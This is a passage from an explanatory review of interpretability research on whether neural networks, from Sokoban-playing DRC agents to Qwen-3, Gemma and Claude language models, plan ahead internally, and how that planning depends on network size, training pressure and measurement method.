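# How signs of internal planning change with network size and training pressure

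## What counts as a sign of planning inside a network

Artificial neural networks usually produce their output in small steps, such as a token (a word or part of a word) for a language model or a move for a network that plays a game. They don't have to work out anything beyond the next step to do this. Yet researchers have found internal activity in some trained networks that corresponds to later words or moves, and have shown that this activity affects the network's output. The networks developed this activity during training, without being designed to.

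Does a network begin to plan in this way, or plan further ahead, when engineers make it larger or train it on harder problems? Biologists ask a similar question about animals when they compare brain size with flexible behaviour across species. Answering it for networks requires a way to tell whether a network plans at all. This is difficult because a network that plans can make exactly the same moves as one that has learned many good habits.

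### Plans, used plans and search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a study of a small network trained on a box-pushing puzzle, gives the plainest definitions. A plan is simply a sequence of future actions. It counts as causally used only if a simple statistical model can extract those actions from the network's present activity, and editing that activity to change the extracted plan also changes the later actions to match. In symbols, if *z*ₜ is the network's internal state now and *s*ₖ is a possible later situation, a simple model *m* must give *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) on average for the actions *a*ₖ still to come, and this must still hold after an edit to *z*ₜ.

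Saying that a network searches is a stronger claim. A network searches if it generates several candidate plans, complete or partial, estimates how each would turn out, and picks the best. It could well not search and still have a plan that causally affects its actions, for instance if training had taught it to produce one decent plan and follow it. Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards that description of their network, though they have low confidence that it doesn't search.

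Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard between the two. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. They drop the older requirement that it make these predictions by consulting an explicit model of its environment. Evaluation is the hardest criterion to establish, and their evidence for it is mostly examples in which a decoded route runs into a problem and the agent then reroutes.

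For text, the actions are words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a language model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also leads the model to choose preceding words that fit. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that already represents *accountant* should write "an" and not "a". Writing "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, could involve forward planning without backward planning. A model may well represent *Austin* as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was.

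Other groups define planning differently. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, count it as forward planning when an earlier position encodes properties of the goal word, and apply the causal requirement only to what they call successful planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a stricter test. They look for an internal feature that points to a future token and whose suppression changes the very next token, changes at least one token between that one and the future token, and removes the future token from the output. If a feature matters only just before the word appears, they class it as improvisation. Read literally, this test excludes the accountant example, since "accountant" directly follows "an" and there is no token in between to change. Papers can therefore disagree about whether models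 plan even when they agree about what the models do.

### Why reading ahead is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen argue that being able to decode a future word from a model's internal activity does not prove that the model planned it, as a good deal of earlier work had assumed. Their example is a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone with access to its internal activity could work out the number it will print five steps later, because the activity contains the current number and the later one is always ten more. Yet the model only has to add two each time.

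Researchers normally decode a network's activity with a probe, a simple model (usually linear) trained to read a chosen quantity from that activity. A linear probe multiplies the activity by one learned vector for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest product. If the probe does well, the information is present in an accessible form, but the network may not use it.

In one of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, probes could often predict a word from a model's internal activity before the model wrote it, but replacing that activity rarely changed the word as expected. They gave several language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They then used small probes to predict which of the four most common animals the model would introduce, based on activity at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, a model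 from Meta, the probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first (F1 combines how often the answers are right with how many of the true cases the probe finds; 1 is perfect). To test whether this activity determined the output, they used activation patching, which replaces internal activity in one run with activity from another. At every layer, they replaced the last-token activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched, and in most cases the animal did not change at all.

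This failure may be partly due to the patch, which changed only one position. The model still had access to the rest of the original prompt, so a plan spread over several positions could have survived. The wording that led up to the animal was also not very specific to it. Many animals can be "small" and "curious", so a model can write those words before it has selected a fox.

Steering is a related kind of edit in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the network's activity at one point and lets the network continue. To get the vector, Maar and colleagues average the activity at the end of a verse's first line over many lines that rhyme with *pain*, then subtract the average for lines that rhyme with *sick*. They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at that one token in a new verse. If the second line now ends with a *pain* rhyme, something at that position affects a word several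 tokens later.

But that something could be either a plan for the coming rhyme or a record of how the first line sounded, which the model looks up when it reaches the end of the second. This is why the backward half of the definition matters so much. To test it, Maar and colleagues delete the first line and the final word of the second, then have the model fill in that word. If it still produces the intended rhyme more often than chance, the middle of the second line was already leading to that rhyme.

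Feature circuits give more detail but take more work to build. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of one of the model's internal blocks using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so each tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as accountancy. Researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output word, and check this map by switching features off or turning them up. The calculation holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier words, so the map omits any influence that works by redirecting attention.

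### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Planning is hard to study in language models because they are large and it is seldom clear which words would need planning. Much of the cleaner evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Most of these studies use a version with an eight-by-eight playable area, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box one square by stepping into it, provided the square beyond has no wall or other box. It cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless that corner is a target the level is lost, perhaps long before the agent runs out of moves. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level efficiently as levels grow.

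The network that most of these studies examine is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced at DeepMind. Its building block is a recurrent layer (a layer with a memory) whose memory has the shape of the board, so that every square has its own small column of numbers, 32 of them in the agents that later work takes apart. DRC(D,N) has D such layers in a stack and runs the whole stack N times before each move. One run of the stack is a tick. With *i*ₜ for the encoded picture of the board at move *t* and *f* for one pass through the stack, the computation is

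*s*ₜ,₀ = *s*ₜ₋₁, then *s*ₜ,ₙ = *f*(*i*ₜ, *s*ₜ,ₙ₋₁) for *n* = 1, …, *N*, and *s*ₜ = *s*ₜ,*N*.

In the first equation, the memory at the end of one move is the starting point for the next. DRC(3,3), the standard version, makes nine sequential layer passes per move, so a 30-move solution takes 270, and work done early is still available later.

Training is "model-free", meaning that no component of the agent is designed to simulate the game. The agent gains reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing, and loses a little with each step. The learning rule makes moves more likely when they led to more reward than expected, so if a DRC agent looks ahead, it is because doing so increased its reward. MuZero, another DeepMind system, instead learns an explicit model of its environment and runs a hand-designed tree search over it.

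### How much each signature shows

Behaviour that generalises is the weakest evidence of planning. Good play on new levels rules out only memorised solutions, and Bush and colleagues object that it could still come from a rich set of rules of thumb that carry over from level to level. Guez and colleagues measured whether their agents solved levels they had never seen, coped with more boxes than they had trained on, and learned from relatively few levels. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour. That choice is defensible, because a network trained to imitate a tree search almost perfectly would have foresight whatever went on inside it, and a definition that excluded it would seem pedantic.

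A gain from extra computation is a somewhat better sign of planning. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, seeing the same board each time, and found that DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Each of these extra steps is called a thinking step, and the rise in levels solved is the thinking-time gain. A fixed mapping from board to move would not improve by seeing the same board again, so the repeated passes must be improving something in the agent's memory. The gain does not show what improved. The absence of a gain doesn't prove much either, because a network that already has enough thinking time during normal play would not benefit from more.

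Decoding future actions from a network reveals more about the content of its plan. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's memory to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. As a control, they trained identical probes on the raw picture of the board, since a probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from memory. The probes on the agent's memory did far better. The group also tested the more obvious idea that the agent stores a list of upcoming actions (left, left, up, right) by training probes for "action in *n* steps". These barely beat their control, despite having 64 times as many parameters. The agent seems to organize its plan by place rather than by time. Testing only for a list would have suggested that the agent had no plan, so a failed probe is evidence against one possible format for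 a plan, not against planning in general.

The strongest evidence comes from edits that change behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, wrote the long route into the agent's memory using the vectors their probes had learned, and checked whether the agent then solved the level by that route. Success shows that the representation can drive behaviour, but it is hard to interpret without a control, since random vectors of similar size also succeeded in roughly 30% of attempts on one type of level. Removing a plan tests whether the agent normally depends on it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified the individual memory channels that hold the plan in DRC(3,3) and wiped what those channels carried over from earlier moves. The agent then solved far fewer levels than it did when other channels were wiped.

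Evidence from edits also varies in strength. Bush and colleagues count an edit as a success only if the agent completes the level by the suboptimal route, whereas the causal scores in *Path Channels* record whether the agent takes a different next action, which is easier to bring about and is weaker evidence of long-range planning. Edits can also be too strong. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed one feature in a model that was writing code, it produced broken syntax. They classify such cases as "can't say" because wrecking the output also removes the planned word. An edit can also fail because the agent replans. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that once they stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed that. No edit of this kind settles whether the network searches, which would require finding rival plans inside it and whatever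 decides between them.

### What "scale" and "pressure" can mean

Claims that planning grows with scale often leave unclear which quantity grew. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and depth is the number of layers with their own weights. Ticks are repeated passes through the same layers, which add sequential computation without adding parameters. Researchers can vary these separately in the DRC family.

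| Agent | Layers with their own weights | Ticks per move | Layer passes in sequence per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 |

DRC(1,9) has the same number of parameters as DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) has only about 300,000 more than DRC(1,1), and its published replica has 1.29 million in total. DRC(3,3) is therefore the larger agent, but in at least two respects at once. The same problem arises with language models, where a bigger member of a family usually has both more parameters and more layers. People sometimes also count training length as part of scale. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million moves, while Guez and colleagues trained theirs for up to a billion, and a network can change a great deal between those points while its parameter count stays the same.

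"Training pressure" covers any feature of the task, data, reward or objective that makes planning useful during training. Difficulty is the obvious example, but the standard difficulty grades in Sokoban are partly circular because they reflect what is hard for this kind of network. Guez and colleagues defined a medium level as one that a trained DRC(1,1), with its memory wiped at every step, could not solve in ten attempts, and drew the hard levels from those that a DRC(3,3) had failed. Irreversibility is a different pressure, since a long level in which every mistake can be undone may require patience more than foresight.

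The penalty per step varies between studies that otherwise look alike. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues use 0.01 points, while the 2024 replication uses 0.1. A solved level earns 14 points (one for each of four boxes and ten for finishing), and an agent that reaches the usual limit of 120 moves loses 1.2 points under the smaller penalty and 12 under the larger. A high penalty favors short solutions, but it also penalizes the agent for any time it spends working one out. The variety of training levels matters too. Guez and colleagues trained on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels, and an agent that sees the same 1,000 levels repeatedly has less need for a general method.

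The training objective may be the largest difference between the two bodies of evidence. In its main phase of training, a language model predicts each word of an existing text, and the text supplies the correct word whether or not the prediction was right. A model that fails to foresee *accountant* and predicts "a" gets one word wrong, then continues from the correct "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that the pressure may be stronger for models trained by reinforcement on their own output. By contrast, a Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner has to play the rest of the level with the box there.

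## Three explanations of when networks come to plan

Signs of planning are stronger in some networks than in others, and researchers explain the difference in three ways. The capacity explanation is that planning takes up a lot of a network, so only larger networks have room for it. The training pressure explanation is that a network of any size learns to plan if its training penalises it for not planning. The measurement explanation is that larger networks may hold more readable information about almost everything, so signs of planning could grow while planning itself stays the same. The three explanations are compatible, but each makes different predictions on its own.

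### Capacity: planning is costly to learn

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, averaged over a huge amount of text. Learning simple regularities, such as which words are common and which tend to follow each other, removes much of the loss. Hanna and Ameisen hypothesise that planning is demanding by comparison, and that a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its loss. Backward planning is especially demanding. Besides a representation of *accountant*, a model needs machinery to turn that representation into the right article. The same machinery is no use in a rhyming couplet, where the model would have to fit most of a line to its last word. The model therefore has to learn backward planning again for each kind of task.

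The benefit of planning can also be small. "A" is much more common than "an", so a model that always writes "a" is usually right, and planning helps only with the remaining cases. Planning for a construction reduces a model's loss by roughly how often the construction comes up times how much the plan improves the prediction. A small model may reduce its loss more by using its parameters for something else. We would then expect planning to appear in common constructions first and spread to others as models grow, which is how Hanna and Ameisen interpret their results. But they compared finished models, so their experiments don't show the order in which any one model learned things, and they didn't directly measure how much capacity planning takes up.

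Guez and colleagues chose a large, general network for their Sokoban agents over one modeled on a known planning algorithm, betting that training would find a planning procedure if the network could represent one. They concluded that both capacity and iteration (repeated ticks) improve performance. Extra layers add capacity and also let the network represent the board at several levels. However, they measured performance by the share of puzzles solved, which is weak evidence of planning.

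Capacity can also set a hard limit. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on problems about which points in a graph are connected. The trained networks kept a set of reachable points for every point at once, and each layer enlarged these sets. The number of points a network could search this way grew exponentially with its number of layers, so a network with too few layers could not finish a large problem. Adding parameters did not solve the networks' difficulty in learning to search larger graphs, but the right mix of training examples helped.

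### Training pressure: planning has to pay

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a detailed theoretical account of when training would produce a network that searches. They call the training process the base optimizer. They use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself searches for high-scoring outputs or plans. Their claims are about search, which requires more than having a plan, and they deliberately include no experiments.

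They argue that training can do the work of choosing good actions in advance, by tuning rules of thumb, or the network can do it at run time, by working out what to do in the case at hand. A few rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training can do all of this work. Chess and Go have too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time relied on a hand-written tree search.

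A toy model makes this more precise. Suppose that an environment contains *N* situations, each requiring completely different behaviour, and that training has a total optimization power of *P* bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Training can use *f*(*x*) of this to build a search procedure, which then contributes *x* bits in whatever situation comes up. It has to spread the remainder over all *N* situations. The best amount of search is the *x* that maximises

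(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

As an illustration, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With 10 situations, the best *x* is 5, so search contributes 5 bits to each situation and tuning contributes 997.5, which means search hardly matters. With 100 situations, search contributes 50 bits and tuning 75. With 200, the whole budget goes into search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are questionable. One is that the situations have nothing in common, which is clearly false of Sokoban, where it's nearly always a bad idea to push a box into a corner that isn't a target.

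They expect several other features of training to matter:

- A preference for simple solutions favours search. A general maze-solver can have a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze, so training might produce the solver even if it only ever uses that maze.
- Predicting people may favour search too, because people plan, and a network that models them could reuse the same machinery. This would apply to language models in particular.
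- A penalty on computation time works against search, since it rewards rules worked out in advance. The step penalty in Sokoban is only partly of this kind, as it applies to moves and not to the ticks within a move.

In this account, training can find a wider range of algorithms in a larger network, so it is more likely to find one that searches, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so", as Hubinger and colleagues put it. They also note that a small network has to compress its behaviour, which favours general procedures over long lists of special cases. This implies that extra capacity could sometimes reduce the need to search.

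Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal consisting of up to *n* sub-goals, and that succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. By offering it choices between pairs of goals and observing which it pursues, one can recover the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

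√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an even chance and *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 when *n* is 10 and about 0.07 when *n* is 100. An agent that is competent at longer goals must therefore know more accurately what actions do, whatever its size or design. Agents that only pursue goals one step away need no such knowledge. This supports the training-pressure view, but only indirectly, because an agent can know what actions do without having a plan. The theorem also doesn't cover Sokoban, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

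Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, where they changed little besides the training objective. Their simplest task uses a star graph, in which several paths lead out from a centre and the network must find the one that reaches a given endpoint. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the paths, so the network has to trace the links to choose the first step correctly. With two paths of five points each, networks trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the level of chance, however much data they had. Larger networks showed a similar pattern. When networks were also trained to predict the token after next, accuracy reached 100% with half a million examples, even though they still produced one token at a time in the test.

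The usual explanation is that a network given the correct earlier steps can learn to follow a path without learning how to choose one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the Clever Hans cheat in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. To remove this shortcut, Huang and colleagues used a tree that branches at every step. Only after this change did next-token training improve as networks grew, though predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, especially for small networks.

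Strong training pressure can also fail to produce planning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks on star graphs to give only the first step, so that a network could not beat guessing without looking ahead. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o reached five after further training on the task. The later GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. Language models trained on six-step problems never beat guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems could then solve some problems with up to eight steps. The models evidently had the capacity for the longer computation, but training on longer problems didn't teach them to do it.

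Hubinger and colleagues would describe this as a problem of reachability. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it finds a complicated procedure only if partial versions of that procedure already help. On a six-step problem with a single graded answer, a partial plan does not improve the score. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the small transformers of Saparov and colleagues, which trained on easy and hard problems together and could look at least 15 steps ahead. The training-pressure view should therefore be qualified to say that making a task harder encourages planning only if training can reach it gradually. The comparison with GPT-4o also does not isolate the effect of size, since GPT-4o had already trained on a vast amount of text. Size did clearly affect how many branches a network could handle.

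### Measurement: larger networks may only be easier to read

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A planning-compatible representation exists at some position and layer if a probe can decode the future word there substantially better than at other positions. A causally active planning site exists if patching in activity from a run with a different planned rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. In all three model families they studied, the signal that probes could read at the line break of a couplet grew with model size, but only Google's Gemma-3-27B used it. Someone relying on probes alone would have concluded that planning grew with size in every family.

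A future word might become more readable for several reasons other than an increase in planning. Ma and Rui suggest that a model may attend from the line break back to the rhyming word and so pick up its sound, without using that information later. Larger models also rhyme more reliably, which makes any good record of the first line a better predictor of how the second will end. Their activity usually consists of more numbers too, which gives a linear probe more inputs to predict from. More generally, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode properties of a sentence that their task doesn't require.

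*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's input constrains all its later activity. A probe that predicts this activity might therefore be reconstructing it from traces of the input, so researchers need controls such as Bush and colleagues' probes on the raw Sokoban board.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes pre-caching, in which a model computes something now because it will help with later tokens, from the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, in which the features that help with the present token also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models so that errors on one token could not adjust the computation at earlier tokens, which meant training no longer rewarded preparation. The results suggested little pre-caching in models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, but more in larger ones. *Understanding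 the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later examined what linear probes trained to predict later tokens were picking up in Google's Gemma 2, and found that pre-cached features contributed less than features that directly helped with the next token. Pre-caching may therefore grow with model size, but how well a probe predicts later tokens is a poor measure of it.

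The measurement view has more difficulty explaining edits that change a network's behaviour as expected, because being able to read information from a network wouldn't by itself make those edits work. On this view, researchers might also miss planning in a large model because an edit failed, just as they might overestimate it because a probe succeeded.

### Where the explanations disagree

The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues shows how capacity and pressure could combine. They note that a network can do only so much computation at run time, which limits *x*. In the illustration above, the best *x* with 100 situations was 50. If the network could reach only 20, adding situations would make no difference, but a larger network would search more. With 10 situations the best *x* was 5, so a larger network would gain nothing. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think that whether a model plans depends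 on its capacity and on the task's complexity, frequency and importance to the loss. The dispute is then mostly about which factor limits planning in a particular network.

Researchers also dispute whether networks use the plans that can be read from them, and whether any answer carries over to animals. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution. Evolution tunes the simple responses of plants directly, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in a new situation. But they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly and may push it towards compact, general procedures, while deep learning sets each weight directly.

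The table gives the predictions of each view on its own, and then of capacity and pressure combined. "Planning" here means causally used plans.

| View | Size rises, pressure fixed | Pressure rises, size fixed | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Planning increases | Little change | Planning increases about as much as from size alone |
| Training pressure | Little change | Planning increases, even in small networks, if training can reach it gradually | Planning increases about as much as from pressure alone |
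| Measurement | Probes read more; edits have no more effect | Probes read more only if the output becomes more predictable; edits have no more effect | Probes read more; edits have no more effect |
| Capacity and pressure combined | Planning increases only where training already rewards it | Planning increases until the network reaches its limit | Planning increases more than from either change alone |

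## Whether planning in language models strengthens with size or only becomes easier to read

If planning in language models grows with size, not only probes but also edits to planned words should work better in larger models. Several groups have tested both on open models. The results depend a good deal on how far ahead the planned word is.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The right choice depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet, in this case *accountant*. They used five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B), and 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Only 105 of these called for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore reported recall separately for each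 article, which is the share of cases calling for that article in which the model wrote it.

A second task used arithmetic prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model should continue with "is" and then "1", so it has to work out the number before it can choose the verb.

| Qwen-3 size | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Features for the planned noun, in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
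| 0.6B and 1.7B | None (always "a") | Very low | Very few active |
| 4B | Intermediate | Just below chance | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 8B | Intermediate, higher than at 4B | Perfect | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Perfect | Many in both cases |

To check whether the small models failed because they couldn't work out the noun or the number, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article or verb and let the models continue. Even the smaller models then produced the intended noun in most cases, and every model produced the right number. The small models usually gave the right number after the wrong verb too, as in "there are 1 dog". So they could do the arithmetic, but the result didn't affect the verb.

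The size at which models succeed also varies with the task and the training, so parameter count alone can't explain when this kind of planning appears. Models were reliable on "is" from 8B but on "an" only at 14B. In a Spanish version, where the model had to choose between *el* and *la*, recall of *la* improved with size but never passed 0.6. Hanna and Ameisen think this may be because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish. All these models had received extra training in following instructions. The base versions, which had not, were slightly better at "an", but none reached high recall of "is", although they could do the arithmetic.

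### Whether the planned noun drives the article

Better recall is only behavioural evidence, so Hanna and Ameisen also looked inside the models for features representing the planned noun. They counted a feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the probability of the noun directly or had the noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. In a typical example from the 14B model, a feature for *accountant* activates other features that promote "an".

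They then set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made the model less likely to write "an" when it should, and multiplying made it much more likely. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the model would write "a" by default. As a control, they edited the same number of randomly chosen features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them never helped.

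Multiplying the features helped the larger models only slightly more than the smaller ones. How reliably the features became active changed more with size. The 4B and 8B models seem to have a partly working mechanism. When the *accountant* feature is active, it pushes them towards "an", but it is often missing or weak in the cases they get wrong. Strengthening a weak representation can correct the article, which a probe couldn't have shown even if it had found the noun easier to read in the larger models.

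The *accountant* feature might also raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two have similar vectors inside the model. In that case the model would not really be working back from the noun to the article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all other features frozen at their original values, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Zeroing then did less harm, and multiplying made the models worse as often as it made them better. Most of the useful effect must therefore pass through later features, including the ones that promote "an".

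Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so writing "an" involves no more planning than writing the first syllable of a name. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where the model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit. In their test with supplied articles, the best models still wrote the intended noun after the wrong article in 30% to 40% of cases, which would be odd if the models stored the noun and its article together.

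Both tasks still put the planned word immediately after the word it affects. So does a test in Chinese, where a noun requires a particular measure word, much as English speakers count cattle by the "head". In ten sentences, swapping the features for one planned noun with those for another changed the measure word as expected in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. Direct effects accounted for around half of this, so the Chinese result is weaker evidence of working backward than the English ones. Together, these tests are good evidence that Qwen-3 models plan one word ahead more reliably as they grow.

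### Planning a line of verse

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and make sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, writes these couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

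Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing *rabbit* made the model end the line with *habit* much more often and also changed the earlier words, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". This example meets both halves of Hanna and Ameisen's definition because the planned word affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for *rabbit* or *green* in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

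This is the clearest published example of a language model planning a whole line, but it comes from one model, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed that model's parameter count, so it can't show whether planning strengthens with size. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised in the other half or their method missed the features. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

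Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3. They had the 32B model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each smaller model for a second line. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if rhymes that match only the vowel, such as *craze* and *page*, also count.

The mechanism looks more like a late lookup than a plan. The larger models show little sign of having chosen a rhyme when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent this position become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copies the rhyme sound from there and picks a word to fit it.

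The test for forward planning was to suppress the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and add those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the 14B model rhymed perfectly only 60% of the time without any edit.

Backward planning was harder to find. In the 8B and 14B models, the edit changed the middle of the line by more than random variation would. To test whether the new wording suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the edited one, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new wording apparently didn't prepare for it. Results for the larger models leaned only slightly towards backward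 planning.

Hanna and Ameisen found more signs of planning over distances of two or three words. In some of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a specific word such as *night* was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also boosted such features while models continued fragments of children's stories. Without the boost, one story continued with a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it. When they boosted *night*, she "saw a cat in the night" instead. When they boosted *dream*, models produced phrases like "recurring dream".

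For each continuation, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the chosen word appeared, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the preceding words had changed to suit it. Larger models produced the word more often and, when their text was coherent, adapted the preceding words more often. Coherence did not improve with size. Even at 14B parameters, only about 10% of continuations passed all three checks. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features work by promoting common phrases that end in the chosen word. The objection about "an accountant" could then apply here too, since a model might store "in the night" as a single phrase.

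### Why two groups disagree about small models

Maar and colleagues reach a more generous conclusion, reporting implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1B to 32B in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. When steered toward a new rhyme at the last word of the first line, models produced it almost as often as they normally produced the original rhyme. Only the models that were worst at rhyming fell well short of that rate.

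Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B followed a first line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with *night*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the models had to fill in the last word without seeing the first line, all of them produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, at close to the same rate for steered and ordinary lines.

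This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's result for Qwen-3, but their test was stricter. Maar and colleagues test whether the wording makes the intended rhyme more likely than chance. A line that breaks off at "bathed in a golden" would pass, even if the model had settled on *light* only three words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the steered wording suits the new rhyme better than the original wording does. The two groups also used different steering methods and prompts.

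In the simpler test, shared subject matter can also look like planning. A first line that ends in *night* is often about darkness, so the second line may be too, and words like *light* would then fit it without any planning. Steering partly addresses this problem because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. But the steering vector comes from averages over many lines, so it could carry some of their subject matter as well as the sound.

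They got a similar result for articles. On questions with answers such as *elephant* and *whale*, steering at the end of the question shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. The smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment always wrote "a", but the two findings are compatible because a steering vector can make "an" more frequent across many samples without making it the model's first choice. The article experiment also had no control for direct effects, so the vector might simply push towards "an" directly.

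Maar and colleagues checked whether steering Gemma-3-27B changed the planned number directly or only by changing the verb before it. In one problem, someone starts with 7 keys and loses 4. Steering the model towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and then "1" in 58%. When they instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number at least partly directly. The effect was unusually strong in this problem. Across all the problems with the answer 3, steering changed the number in only 9% of samples.

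Most of Maar and colleagues' planning measures were higher in larger models and in models with extra training in following instructions. But larger models also rhyme better, and the measures rise with rhyming ability. When the researchers looked only at cases where the models rhymed reliably, the measures agreed with each other much less. Some of the apparent growth in planning could therefore just be better rhyming.

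Another measure was how early in the second line steering first changed the model's predictions. If larger models planned further ahead, we would expect that change to come earlier in the line. Model sizes differed much less on this measure than on the others.

Planning for a particular word may depend more on model size than planning for a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models between *night* and *light*, which rhyme. They could shift the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words emerges in larger models, and the *rabbit* example from Claude 3.5 Haiku would fit this. But the two Gemma models also belong to different generations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

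### Information that models hold but may not use

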